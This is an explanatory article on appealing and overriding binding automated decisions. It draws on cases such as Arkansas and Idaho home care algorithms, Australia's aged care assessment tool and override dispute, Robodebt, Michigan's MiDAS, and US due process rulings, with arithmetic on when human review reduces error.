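# Appeals and overrides for binding AI determinations

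## What is a binding AI determination, and what can undo one?

A binding AI determination is an automated output that takes effect on a person's money, rights or speech unless someone changes it. Welfare agencies use such outputs to set or cancel payments, social media platforms use them to remove posts and accounts, and some financial contracts use them to pay out automatically. There are two main ways to undo one. The affected person can appeal by asking someone with authority to reconsider, or someone with power over the system can override the output, whether or not anyone complained. Much of the law on both predates computers and rests on the assumption that an official made the decision and can explain it.

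A home care programme in Arkansas shows each step of a binding determination, from input to effect. The state pays for aides who help elderly and disabled people at home, so that they can stay out of institutions. A nurse had judged that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, should get 56 hours of help a week, the maximum. In 2016 an assessor asked her the usual questions, typed the answers into a computer and told her that she would now get 32 hours, as Lecher reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018).

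Her condition had not improved. The state had changed how it turned her answers into hours of care. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by lawyers who fought the cuts, nurses had since 2013 asked each person more than 280 questions and then chosen the hours themselves. From 2016 they still asked the questions, but an algorithm sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Lecher found that only about 60 of the questions counted, and for some people a score of three instead of four on one of them meant dozens fewer hours a month. The state then sent recipients a notice. Those who appealed within 10 days kept their old hours until the hearing, but risked owing the state for that care if they lost. The cut stood for anyone who did nothing. A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of the people on the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours.

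### How an output becomes binding

The nurses' questionnaire informed a decision before 2016 and produced one afterwards, with much the same questions. Whether an output is advice or a decision therefore depends on its place in the process, not on the kind of software. Australian courts ask whether a step is "final or operative and determinative", a test that the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) sets out. A program that stops a claimant's payment meets this test, but one that pulls up the claimant's records for an official to read does not. An output can get this force from law, a contract, code that moves the money itself, or habit.

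Legislation is the plainest source of binding force. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the secretary of a department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how one such system came to cancel payments unlawfully. When a job seeker had repeatedly missed appointments or other obligations, an official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none and recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the payment at once. In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the relevant section, so that someone had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. Nobody updated the system, and it unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments before the secretary halted such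 cancellations in July 2024. The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 Australian Acts that authorise automated decisions, with varying safeguards.

The parties to a contract can agree in advance to accept a system's output. A platform's terms of service may let it suspend an account based on a classifier's output, and some crop insurance pays a fixed sum when a rain gauge reads below a set level, regardless of the farmer's actual loss. Health insurance is partly similar, since the plan lets the insurer decide first what it will pay for. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026) reports law professor Jennifer Oliva's proposal that regulators require safety checks before insurers use software to approve, deny or shorten care.

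Code can also carry out its own result. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under stated conditions. The program has no direct access to outside events, so it relies on a mechanism called an oracle to supply that information. Prediction-market payouts often work this way. A court may still find that the wrong person got the money, but unless the designers built in a delay for disputes, the money will already have been paid, perhaps to an anonymous recipient.

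Habit is harder to see, because on paper a human decides. The Attorney-General's Department gives as one example of automation an official who signs a computer's recommended decision without doing any analysis of their own. The European Union's highest court, the CJEU, considered a version of this involving two companies in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt, and a bank then grants or refuses the loan. The court held that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision under EU data protection law where the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary forum, the court relied on the German judges' finding that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

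A signer who never disagrees with the machine is not necessarily signing out of habit, though, because the machine might be right every time. What the signer does before signing is better evidence. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), takes roughly this approach. The test is whether the AI output is a "principal basis" for the decision. OPM's view is that it generally is not if an official independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the logic before adopting the result. Human oversight alone does not take a use outside the rules.

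### Fixed rules and machine learning

The Arkansas algorithm was a set of fixed rules, like a flowchart, that filled about 20 printed pages. Australia's Attorney-General's Department says most automated decisions in the Australian government also follow fixed rules. In the department's hypothetical examples, a fixed-rule program might approve a payment if the applicant's identity document shows an age over 18, while a machine-learning program might look for patterns in past rulings on what counts as a charitable purpose and infer whether a new application qualifies. The department says the same administrative law applies to both kinds of program and to human officials.

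Someone who wants to appeal also faces much the same problem of finding out which facts counted, whether they were correct, whether the rule was lawful and who has the authority to replace the result. Simple rules do not make this easy. Legal Aid of Arkansas reports that the director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in their department who could explain it. One fault was discovered only in court, after a lawyer asked Brant Fries, whose organisation had designed the instrument, to work out a plaintiff's category by hand. The state then admitted that it had used the wrong calculation for her. A separate fault in the coding of cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

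Faults are easier to trace in fixed-rule software than in machine learning. An expert can trace a fixed-rule error to a line of code, correct it and list everyone it affected. The Attorney-General's Department notes that with machine learning, even the programmers may be unable to give the reasons for a particular outcome. A reviewer can still decide the case again from the claimant's evidence, but is less likely to find out why the first decision was wrong or who else received a similar wrong decision.

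### Appeals, overrides and the people who decide them

An appeal is started by the affected person. In Arkansas, for example, a recipient can appeal by writing to the state's hearings office within 30 days of the notice. An override is started by someone with power over the system. In Idaho, managers could raise a disabled person's software-assigned care budget, but only if they found that the person's "health and safety" required it. Nobody had defined that phrase, and in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, Brown, Richardson and colleagues connect it with deep cuts and long appeals.

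Those drafting a law must decide how wide to make a power to override. In its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), written for officials who prepare Australian bills, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel expected new laws to let a person substitute their own decision when the system's was not "the correct or preferable one". It also asked whether that person should have a duty to consider using the power when an applicant requests it. The 2026 version drops the paragraph on substitution and refers drafters to the Attorney-General's Department for current safeguards.

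The difference between appeal and override matters most when one fault has hit many people. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that winning an appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged, so the next person has to appeal against the same problem. In emails that Lecher saw, Arkansas officials discussing how to handle the cerebral palsy error suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to contest it, though those people could hardly have known there was anything to contest. One official eventually concluded that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do", which is a case for an override.

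Some appeal bodies can replace a decision, while others can only strike it down. In merits review, the reviewer decides the case afresh and can substitute a new result. For example, a tribunal might hear from a claimant's doctor and set the care at 50 hours. In judicial review, a court asks whether the decision was lawful, and if it was not, the agency usually has to decide again. The Arkansas litigation was judicial review. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary ban on cutting the plaintiffs' hours because their challenge to the new rule was likely to succeed. The court did not set the hours itself.

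Reviewers can fail to correct a wrong determination even when they have the power to do so. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, a caseworker might have a hospital letter saying that a claimant cannot stand, yet still approve the hours of care that the computer gives to people who can walk. Experiments are needed to establish how common this is among real reviewers. The problem in Idaho was different. According to the lawyer who sued the state, people hearing appeals said that questioning the formula was beyond their authority and expertise. They could not understand the calculation, so they had no contrary evidence to ignore.

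A decision-maker is captured when a party with a stake in its decisions controls or steadily influences it. An insurer, for example, could capture outside doctors by renewing the contracts of only those who uphold its refusals. A party with a stake can also weaken review without controlling any reviewer. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) describes how this happened with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used averaged income to raise 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. When the government lost at the first tier of the merits review tribunal, it did not appeal, so the rulings stayed out of public view. The scheme ran for more than three years, until a court case on a point of law ended it.

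### When review reduces error

Suppose that every reviewer is honest and alert. Review can still make things worse, and a little arithmetic shows when. Let *e* be the error rate, the share of all determinations that are wrong. A reviewer looks at every case, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. Two groups of errors remain at the end: the wrong determinations that the reviewer missed, and the right ones that the reviewer changed. The final error rate is

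*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

and it is lower than *e* only if *e·c* is greater than (1 − *e*)*·f*.

A reviewer who corrects most wrong determinations can still increase the total number of errors. Suppose 5% of 10,000 determinations are wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ones but makes 4% of the right ones wrong. The reviewer corrects 300 of the 500 wrong determinations, leaving 200, and introduces errors into 380 of the 9,500 right ones. There are now 580 errors, so the error rate has risen from 5% to 5.8%. More than half of the reviewer's 680 changes are mistakes.

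This happens because right determinations outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so *c* has to be more than 19 times *f* for review to reduce errors. With a less accurate machine, the same reviewer would help, lowering an initial error rate of 20% to 11.2%. The break-even point is an initial error rate of 6.25%. If the machine errs in only 1% of cases, this reviewer raises the rate to about 4.4%. So a review process that reduced errors when an agency bought its software can become harmful as the software improves, even if the reviewers don't change.

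Real appeals give better results than this because people do not appeal at random. If half of the 500 people with wrong determinations appeal, and only 2% of those with right ones do, the reviewer sees 250 wrong cases and 190 right ones. The reviewer corrects 150 of the wrong cases and makes about 8 of the right ones wrong, so the overall error rate falls to roughly 3.6%. This improvement depends on people being able to tell that something is wrong, which people in Arkansas often could not do. It also depends on *c*, and a hearing officer who cannot see a coding fault will correct few of the errors it causes.

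The formula also counts all errors equally. If wrongly cutting someone's care does more harm than wrongly leaving it in place, a reviewer who adds to the number of errors may still reduce the harm. In the 5% example, correcting a wrongful cut would need to matter only about 1.3 times as much as avoiding a wrongful reversal for review to reduce harm. An agency can raise the standard of review, meaning how wrong a determination must be before the reviewer may change it. That should lower *f*, but it will usually lower *c* as well, so whether it helps depends on which falls faster.

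Arkansas officials defended their algorithm partly on these lines. They said that the old system gave nurses wide discretion and so was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though recipients replied that the state had shown little evidence of this. The federal Medicaid agency told the state that it "may not use nurse discretion" to allocate hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Australian senators, by contrast, have voted for a bill to let humans override an aged care tool, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. Both choices carry a risk, because a nurse who can restore 24 hours to someone the algorithm misjudged can also add or remove 24 hours where the algorithm was right, and a ban on overrides blocks the corrections along with the mistakes.

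## What happens when nobody may change the machine's answer?

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), the aged care tool that divided the Australian Senate, sets how much home care the government will pay for an older person to receive. Since 1 November 2025, neither the assessor who has spoken with the person nor the official who signs the decision has had the power to change the level of ongoing home support that the tool produces.

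### How the tool sets a funding level

The money comes through a programme called Support at Home. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight levels of ongoing help, each with its own quarterly budget. To place someone on a level, an assessor visits or phones and asks a long set of questions, which can take three hours if the person's needs are complex. The assessment tool includes 11 established clinical tests, for things such as memory and mobility, and the assessor uses whichever apply.

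The assessor then runs an algorithm on the answers. According to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, the calculation has three layers. The first covers what the person can and cannot do. The second covers how well existing help, such as a husband who does all the cooking, meets the person's needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's care more complex than that of someone with the same abilities and help. This layer consists of regression equations, in which each factor has a weight estimated from data. The result is a Support at Home level, a place in a more basic home support programme, or no ongoing home support. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority.

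Assessors can also type notes, but officials told a Senate inquiry that the algorithm does not use them, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The notes help the assessor write a support plan once the level is known. If a daughter mentions that her father leaves the gas on at night, her warning can affect his funding only if one of the scored questions covers that danger.

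A second official, the assessment delegate, makes the formal decision. When Senator David Pocock asked what the point of this person was, Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, answered that the delegate checks whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly. "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm," she said. People therefore still judge whether the answers describe the older person accurately, but not whether the level is enough.

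### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the aged care assessment tool when they tried it out on actors in 2022, and departmental guidance from May 2025 promised them an override. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department removed it before the launch. The Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove it was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. If both accounts are right, the department promised assessors an override about a year after the government had decided to remove it.

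The department issued a revised manual just before the launch. The software kept its override function, which prompts the assessor for a reason, but the manual limited its use to residential care and short-term help such as end-of-life care. Assessors were not allowed to use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing support. The department also planned to monitor overrides and raise any improper ones with the assessors' employers. An instruction and a reading of the law therefore prevented a change that the software itself would have allowed.

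The department bases the override ban on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets the criteria for each level. In its view, someone who meets the criteria for level 5 must get level 5. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the section does not mention overrides and that the ban appears in a user guide. He sits on the committee that scrutinised the rules, and he said nobody had suggested to the committee that such a ban would follow.

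Strict criteria can rule out a different answer without mentioning overrides, so the absence of that word doesn't settle much. A bigger problem for the department is that the rules leave out part of the calculation. One official wrote in October 2025 that they spell out the first two layers but not the regression equations in the third. A delegate who has only the rules therefore cannot fully check that the person meets the criteria, and has to trust the output on that point.

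### The government's case for a binding result

Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the inquiry that the old system gave people with similar needs very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at level four, the highest under the old system, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. He also said some people got more funding than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion in unspent package money. The regional gap is fairly good evidence of inconsistency, though some of it could reflect sicker populations, and it doesn't show which regions had the right share. The unspent money is weaker evidence of overfunding, since people may also leave money unspent because they can't find a carer.

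The government also objects to the cost of restoring the override. In July 2026 the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said that a bill to do so would cost $6–11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these figures unsubstantiated, but it is plausible that the bill would increase both spending and waiting times. Aged Care Insite describes the bill as letting assessors step in where the tool has understated someone's needs or priority, and overrides in that direction can only add to spending. If the total budget is fixed, a higher level for one person means a longer wait for someone else. About 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO).

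Rae also said that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". That is hard to reconcile with a cost of billions, unless assessors would also raise the levels of many people whom the tool had classified correctly, which they might. To find out, the department could have several clinicians assess the same people without seeing the tool's result, and then compare their levels with each other and with the tool's. If the clinicians mostly agreed with each other and disagreed with the tool, the tool would probably be wrong. If they disagreed widely among themselves, the government's worry about discretion would seem much more justified. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the tool in 2026, did not test its clinical accuracy or estimate how often it was wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

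The government also says that the tool follows rules and is not AI. The audit office likewise calls it a "rules-based algorithm", and an official wrote in the released papers that outside experts could examine it because "it is not a black box model". Fixed rules make faults easier to trace, but only for someone who has the equations, and outsiders did not have them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. Later that month, the Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box", and that it was not yet clear whether experts could use the published information to reproduce the results.

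The point about AI also doesn't answer the complaint about overrides. A readable rule can still give a bad result for someone its designers did not anticipate, and assessors cannot depart from it even when they understand it fully.

### The clinicians' case

Motor neurone disease is the clearest example of such a bad result. It can take away the ability to walk, swallow and speak within months, so a level of care that suits someone at the assessment may soon be far too low. Liao reports that the tool repeatedly failed to account for how urgent these cases were. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease. This corrected the rule and should help everyone with that diagnosis, but it came seven months after the launch. People with a rarer illness, or an unusual combination of common ones, may not have a charity to press their case.

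Critics also doubt that anyone has shown the tool to be accurate. According to an analysis in Aged Care Insite, each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate, and these errors compound when the tool combines the tests. Random errors in different tests can, however, partly cancel out. The analysis also describes a risk that the tool systematically understates problems with memory, safety and complex care, and a consistent bias like this would not cancel out. It cites a lack of studies on how well the combined assessment predicts the services people go on to use or how they fare.

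The department replies that it tested the tool on a large scale. In a 2023 trial it collected 22,002 assessments, and it hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry found that assessors had seldom used the memory and cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. The firm mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that ran alongside human funding decisions. It said it would be "prudent" to run such a system for a while with no direct effect on funding, and that its review did not cover whether the tool was good enough to replace the human decision-maker.

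Liao, by contrast, cites evidence given to the Senate that the algorithm "was never trialled before rollout". The two accounts seem to describe different things, because the department tested the questions and gathered data for building an algorithm. The Ombudsman noted that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Neither account shows how well the final algorithm performs when its result is binding.

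Complaints suggest that there are errors, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of wrong outcomes, but providers earn more when their clients have bigger budgets, and the examples aren't a random sample. Requests for review rose from 170 in all of 2024–25, under the old system, to 989 between November 2025 and early June 2026. Of the 606 that the department had finalised by then, it had changed 132 decisions and affirmed 92, while people had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. These figures leave 65 requests unaccounted for. The department changed 59% of the 224 decisions that it either changed or affirmed. Reviewers work under the same criteria as delegates, so they were probably correcting facts in the assessment rather than overruling the formula.

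### Where the bill and the tool stand

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill to restore the override in June 2026, with the Greens and Pocock as co-sponsors. It would let qualified assessors change the tool's output, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 the right to a reassessment if they believe the result was wrong. The Senate passed it on 2 July, with only the governing Labor party opposed. The bill would also have to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In late October, the Ombudsman reported that assessors still had no authority to replace the tool's decisions.

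The government chose to make smaller changes. Before 29 June 2026, the software locked an assessment once the assessor finalised it. Since then, delegates have been able to send an assessment back for changes and see both the original and new results, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. This helps if the assessor ticked the wrong box. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, said it was "not really a fix", because the formula stays the same.

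Editing could also bring discretion back in a less visible form. Suppose an assessor thinks that level 4 is too low for a man who can just about manage the stairs. The assessor can't choose level 5, but can revise the answer about stairs, and recording slightly more difficulty might be enough to raise the level. An open override would leave a record of the disagreement and the reason for it. Edited answers would hide the disagreement and corrupt the data that the department needs to improve the tool. There is no evidence yet on how often this happens.

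On the day the bill passed the Senate, Rae promised another route that would let delegates refer difficult cases to the head of the department, who could then use discretion. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. The Ombudsman had recommended a broader change, a law letting delegates themselves substitute a decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to act on it. In November 2026, a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). A separate independent review of the tool is due in the first half of 2027.

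### Disability budgets and the tribunal

Australia is moving towards a similar model in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with lasting disabilities. Under the older planning method, an official decides which supports are reasonable and necessary for a person, and a tribunal that disagrees can substitute its own decision. A 2024 amendment to the scheme's Act provides for a new method, in which an assessor records the person's support needs and a set calculation turns them into a total budget.

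In law, an official still approves each plan and the person can still ask for a review. But Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that, according to staff briefings, a computer program would generate the plans and staff would have no discretion to amend them. The tribunal would be able to send a case back for another assessment, but not to change the plan or restore the funding. Both accounts can be true, because a person can keep the right to a review even if the reviewer can no longer decide the result.

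This matters most when the calculation itself is wrong. Suppose a physiotherapist convinces the tribunal that a man needs two carers to lift him safely. Under the older method, the tribunal could add the second carer to his plan. Under the method that staff heard about, it could only order a new assessment. If the first assessor overlooked the lifting, a new assessment should solve the problem. But if the formula doesn't count lifting heavily enough, even a perfect second assessment will produce the same inadequate budget, and another appeal could end the same way.

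Weisenberger (2026), in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, argues that taking humans out of the process will damage people's lives. The government's main concern is spending. A further NDIS bill was before the Senate in August 2026, and SBS News expected it to pass that week with the opposition Coalition's support (*NDIS reforms set to become law*, 2026). The bill largely kept cuts from the May budget, which forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years. Those savings are less certain if a tribunal can raise individual participants' budgets, so a government has a reason to limit the tribunal's powers even if its rulings are good.

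### Robodebt: winning appeals against an unlawful method

Critics of the aged care tool often compare it to Robodebt, the Australian welfare debt scheme. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight. Robodebt's central fault was that, when it lacked better information, it took the person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging her $26,000 over the year would give her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. The department would then ask her to repay benefits she had been entitled to.

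People could appeal, and many won, but as Carney described, the government did not challenge its losses at the tribunal's first tier. Each ruling settled one person's debt without binding the department in other cases, and other people's lawyers could not cite it or even know about it. If the department had appealed, a higher tier that published its decisions would have considered whether averaging was lawful, and the question might have reached a court whose ruling would have bound the department in every case. By not appealing, the department lost individual debts but avoided the risk of a public loss that would have endangered all of them.

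The department could also end a court case by giving the person what they asked for. After Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, it recalculated her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide about her. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, also had her debt wiped, but her lawyers continued the case, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt had no lawful basis. Because the concession applied to the method behind the debt, it affected many cases besides hers.

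The comparison with aged care is only partly fair, because Robodebt's averaging had no legal authority, while the home care levels come from criteria in the Aged Care Rules. A court might find the IAT lawful and still have no power to rule that its levels are too low. The parallel is stronger on safeguards. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended that automated decisions come with a route to review, plain-language explanations and published algorithms, and that a body monitor and audit them. The Ombudsman found that the department had complied with neither recommendation for the IAT.

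### MiDAS: fraud findings without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared what workers had told the agency with what employers had reported. It treated a mismatch as possible fraud and sent the worker a questionnaire. If the worker did not reply within about ten days, or gave an answer the system counted as an admission, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding without an official reviewing the case. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment and interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

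Many of the letters went to old addresses, or to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the ordinary appeal period had ended. The courts then had to consider whether this had denied them a constitutional right to a hearing.

The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. It later reviewed 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and reversed about 85% of them. An earlier review of about 22,000 of the automatic cases produced the better-known reversal rate of 93%. The reversals concern only fraud, so some of the people cleared may still have received money by mistake.

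The agency also reversed about 44% of another 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, so having a person somewhere in the process was not nearly enough to make the findings reliable. We can't tell whether human involvement halved the errors, because staff may have handled different kinds of case.

### Discretion and correction

A government can have good reasons to stop officials from adjusting results case by case. Discretion costs money, and it may favour people who are articulate or who happen to get a sympathetic assessor. But a government can hold officials to a strict rule and still let someone correct factual errors, change the rule if it turns out to be bad, and reopen earlier cases decided under it.

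The remedy a person needs depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose an assessor records that a woman's husband helps her wash and dress, but he has moved into a nursing home. The recorded fact is wrong, even though the rule may be fine. In the aged care system, her delegate can now return the assessment, or she can ask for a reconsideration within 28 days of receiving the decision. A worker in Michigan with an equally simple mistake on file had no real chance to correct it if the notice went to an account they no longer used.

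Now suppose every answer is right, but the woman has seizures at night and the formula gives them no weight. Editing the assessment will not help her, and a reviewer applying the same criteria should reach the same level. She needs someone who can make an exception or change the formula, and her assessor and delegate can do neither until the new route opens in January 2027. Even then, under the plan Rae described, the delegate would decide whether to refer her case. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which welcomed the plan, has asked the government to clarify how people like her could appeal.

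## Who can overturn an automated government decision?

Someone who wants to overturn an automated government decision usually has to start with the agency that made it. If the agency refuses, the person may be able to go to an independent tribunal, and then to a court. The reviewers become more independent at each step, but not more powerful. A tribunal can often decide how much money or care a person should get, while a court usually can't.

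### Reconsideration, tribunals and courts

Australia's social security system has all three levels. A claimant must first ask the agency to reconsider, and the case normally goes to an authorised review officer who did not make the original decision. The officer can look at the agency's records and new evidence from the claimant, such as payslips, and can replace the decision. Reconsideration costs little and should be quick, though a backlog has built up in aged care. The main weakness is that the officer works for the same agency and follows the same policies. An officer could easily correct a Robodebt letter that named the wrong employer, but was badly placed to declare income averaging unlawful.

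The next level is the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced an older tribunal in October 2024. Its members are independent of the agency, and social security claimants pay no fee. The tribunal conducts merits review, so its members can consider new evidence and substitute their own decision. They can also send the case back with instructions. Under the planned NDIS changes, that may be their only option for disability budgets.

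The nearest American equivalent is the "fair hearing" in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme that pays for home care in Arkansas. The hearing officer may work for the state but can't have been directly involved in the original decision. Federal rules ordinarily give the state 90 days from the request to take final action. They also let a state refuse a hearing if the only issue is a law that requires an automatic change for some or all recipients. A recipient who says the assessor misheard him will therefore get a hearing, but the state may refuse one if his only complaint is that the new formula is unfair.

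A court can consider the formula itself. The judge mostly works from the material the agency had, but a lawsuit can force officials to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Some of the Arkansas faults became known this way. The judge can cancel a decision, declare the method behind it unlawful or forbid the agency to use that method. The agency then usually decides the case again.

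Courts can take years to review an automated decision. Carney calls judicial review of Robodebt "intolerably slow" and contrasts it with a 1977 case about unemployment payments to school leavers, which Australia's highest court decided within months. That suggests judicial review need not be slow, although Robodebt was harder to challenge because the government kept its workings secret.

Very few people get as far as a tribunal. Carney calculates that about one in 2,000 of the faulty Robodebt debts reached external review, or roughly 400 of the 794,000. He could calculate this only because a class action established how many debts were wrong and royal commission staff searched the tribunal's cases by hand. Nobody knows how many people stopped after an unsuccessful internal review. Some people may have succeeded at internal review, but most of the others probably paid, gave up or never realised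 that the debt was false. The scheme raised up to 20,000 debts a week, about as many as staff had previously calculated in a year, so a review process that relied on individual complaints had little chance of keeping up.

Parliament has since tried to make individual appeals help other people affected by the same fault. The tribunal's leaders can now refer a fault that may affect many people to the department, the minister or the Administrative Review Council. The department must then report within three months what it will do, but it does not have to fix the fault. The first referral, in December 2024, concerned earnings that the department had apparently assigned to the wrong fortnights. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts, but the council decided not to hold an inquiry. Carney also notes that the tribunal did not detect or refer the unlawful cancellations of job seekers'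 payments that began in 2022.

### When must a hearing come first?

A successful appeal may come too late for someone who needed the money in the meantime. In the United States, the Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without "due process of law", and the courts treat a benefit to which someone is legally entitled as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare in New York City, which let recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments but offered an oral hearing only afterwards. The court ruled by five votes to three that the hearing had to come first, because a person who is wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting.

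The court also required the city to tell recipients why it planned to stop the payments, and to let them speak, present evidence, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer to the hearing. The person deciding had to be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons. An agency that relies on a formula may find some of these requirements hard to meet. A recipient can ask a caseworker why she thinks he is living with his sister, but he can't question a score in the same way, and a hearing officer who doesn't understand the score can hardly give reasons for accepting it.

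Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court refused to extend the same protection to everyone who loses a benefit. George Eldridge had lost his disability payments and could have a hearing only afterwards. The court held by six votes to two that this was enough. It weighed three factors, which American courts still use:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
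- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative work of the safeguard

Disability payments, unlike welfare, did not depend on being poor, so the court thought Eldridge was less likely to be destitute. It also thought doctors' reports were more reliable than the disputed personal details in many welfare cases. If he won later, he could get back pay, though the court accepted that he might have to wait more than a year. It put little weight on the available error statistics, which ranged from 3.3% of all decisions reversed to 58.6% of certain appealed ones.

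### The Mathews test applied to a cut in home care

Bradley Ledgerwood, whose name is on the Arkansas case, has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and move. His parents cared for him, and the state paid for 56 hours a week. Brown and colleagues report that the new algorithm cut this to 32, although his condition had not changed. The money no longer covered his mother's work, and the family began to consider a nursing facility.

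His private interest is closer to that of the welfare recipients in *Goldberg* than to Eldridge's, because someone who can't get out of bed without help can't wait a year for it. Back pay is also a poor remedy for lost care. It can cover the hours his mother worked unpaid, but it can't make up for meals he missed because nobody was there to give them to him. A move to a nursing facility might also be hard to reverse.

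The risk of error was substantial. A small change in one answer could reduce some people's care by dozens of hours a month, and the software contained faults that the state found only after people sued. An oral hearing alone would do little to reduce this risk, because even if Ledgerwood described his needs perfectly, the hearing officer could still run the same answers through the same faulty code. He would gain more from a worksheet showing which of his answers counted, which group they put him in and what would have put him in a different one. A lawyer or nurse could then check the calculation before the hearing.

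The government would have to pay for the hearing and, if the old hours continue in the meantime, for more care. If care costs $20 an hour, the disputed 24 hours would cost $480 a week, or about $6,200 over 90 days. That is a serious expense if thousands of people appeal, but the state wastes the money only when the cut was right.

The worksheet is much easier to justify. Suppose it costs $50 per case and lowers the chance of an uncorrected wrong cut from 10% to 7%. It is then worth having if a wrong cut does more than about $1,670 of harm ($50 ÷ 0.03). The missing care alone costs $480 a week, so a wrong cut does that much harm in about three and a half weeks. The Supreme Court did not require numbers like these, and a judge could weigh the factors differently. But on any plausible figures, the test seems to favour giving Ledgerwood the calculation and a hearing before the cut.

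The test works less well for faults that affect small groups, because the *Mathews* court said that procedures should fit typical cases and not rare exceptions. A program might be right for 95% of people and wrong for nearly everyone with one condition. Judging it by overall accuracy would suggest that it needs few safeguards, which would leave people with that condition almost unprotected. An agency could find such a fault by testing the program on each group before using it, but no individual hearing can do that testing.

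### Formulas that people could not check

The Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, is one of the clearest rulings on an automated benefit. From 2011, an assessor scored how much help each disabled person needed with tasks such as eating and dressing, then entered the scores into a tool that calculated the person's budget. Lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union soon began to hear from people who did not know why their budgets had fallen. The lawsuit grew to cover more than 4,000 people.

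In 2016 a federal judge ruled that Idaho had violated due process. According to Brown and colleagues, he found that the state had built the tool from a small, unrepresentative set of data, and that copying so many figures by hand created a "high likelihood of human error". The state knew that it had to update the tool each year to match current costs, but didn't. It had no process to check whether the budgets met people's needs, and it did not give people a copy of the assessment form or let them see all their results. People appealing against a budget therefore had to challenge it without knowing how the state had calculated it. Litigation was still under way in 2020.

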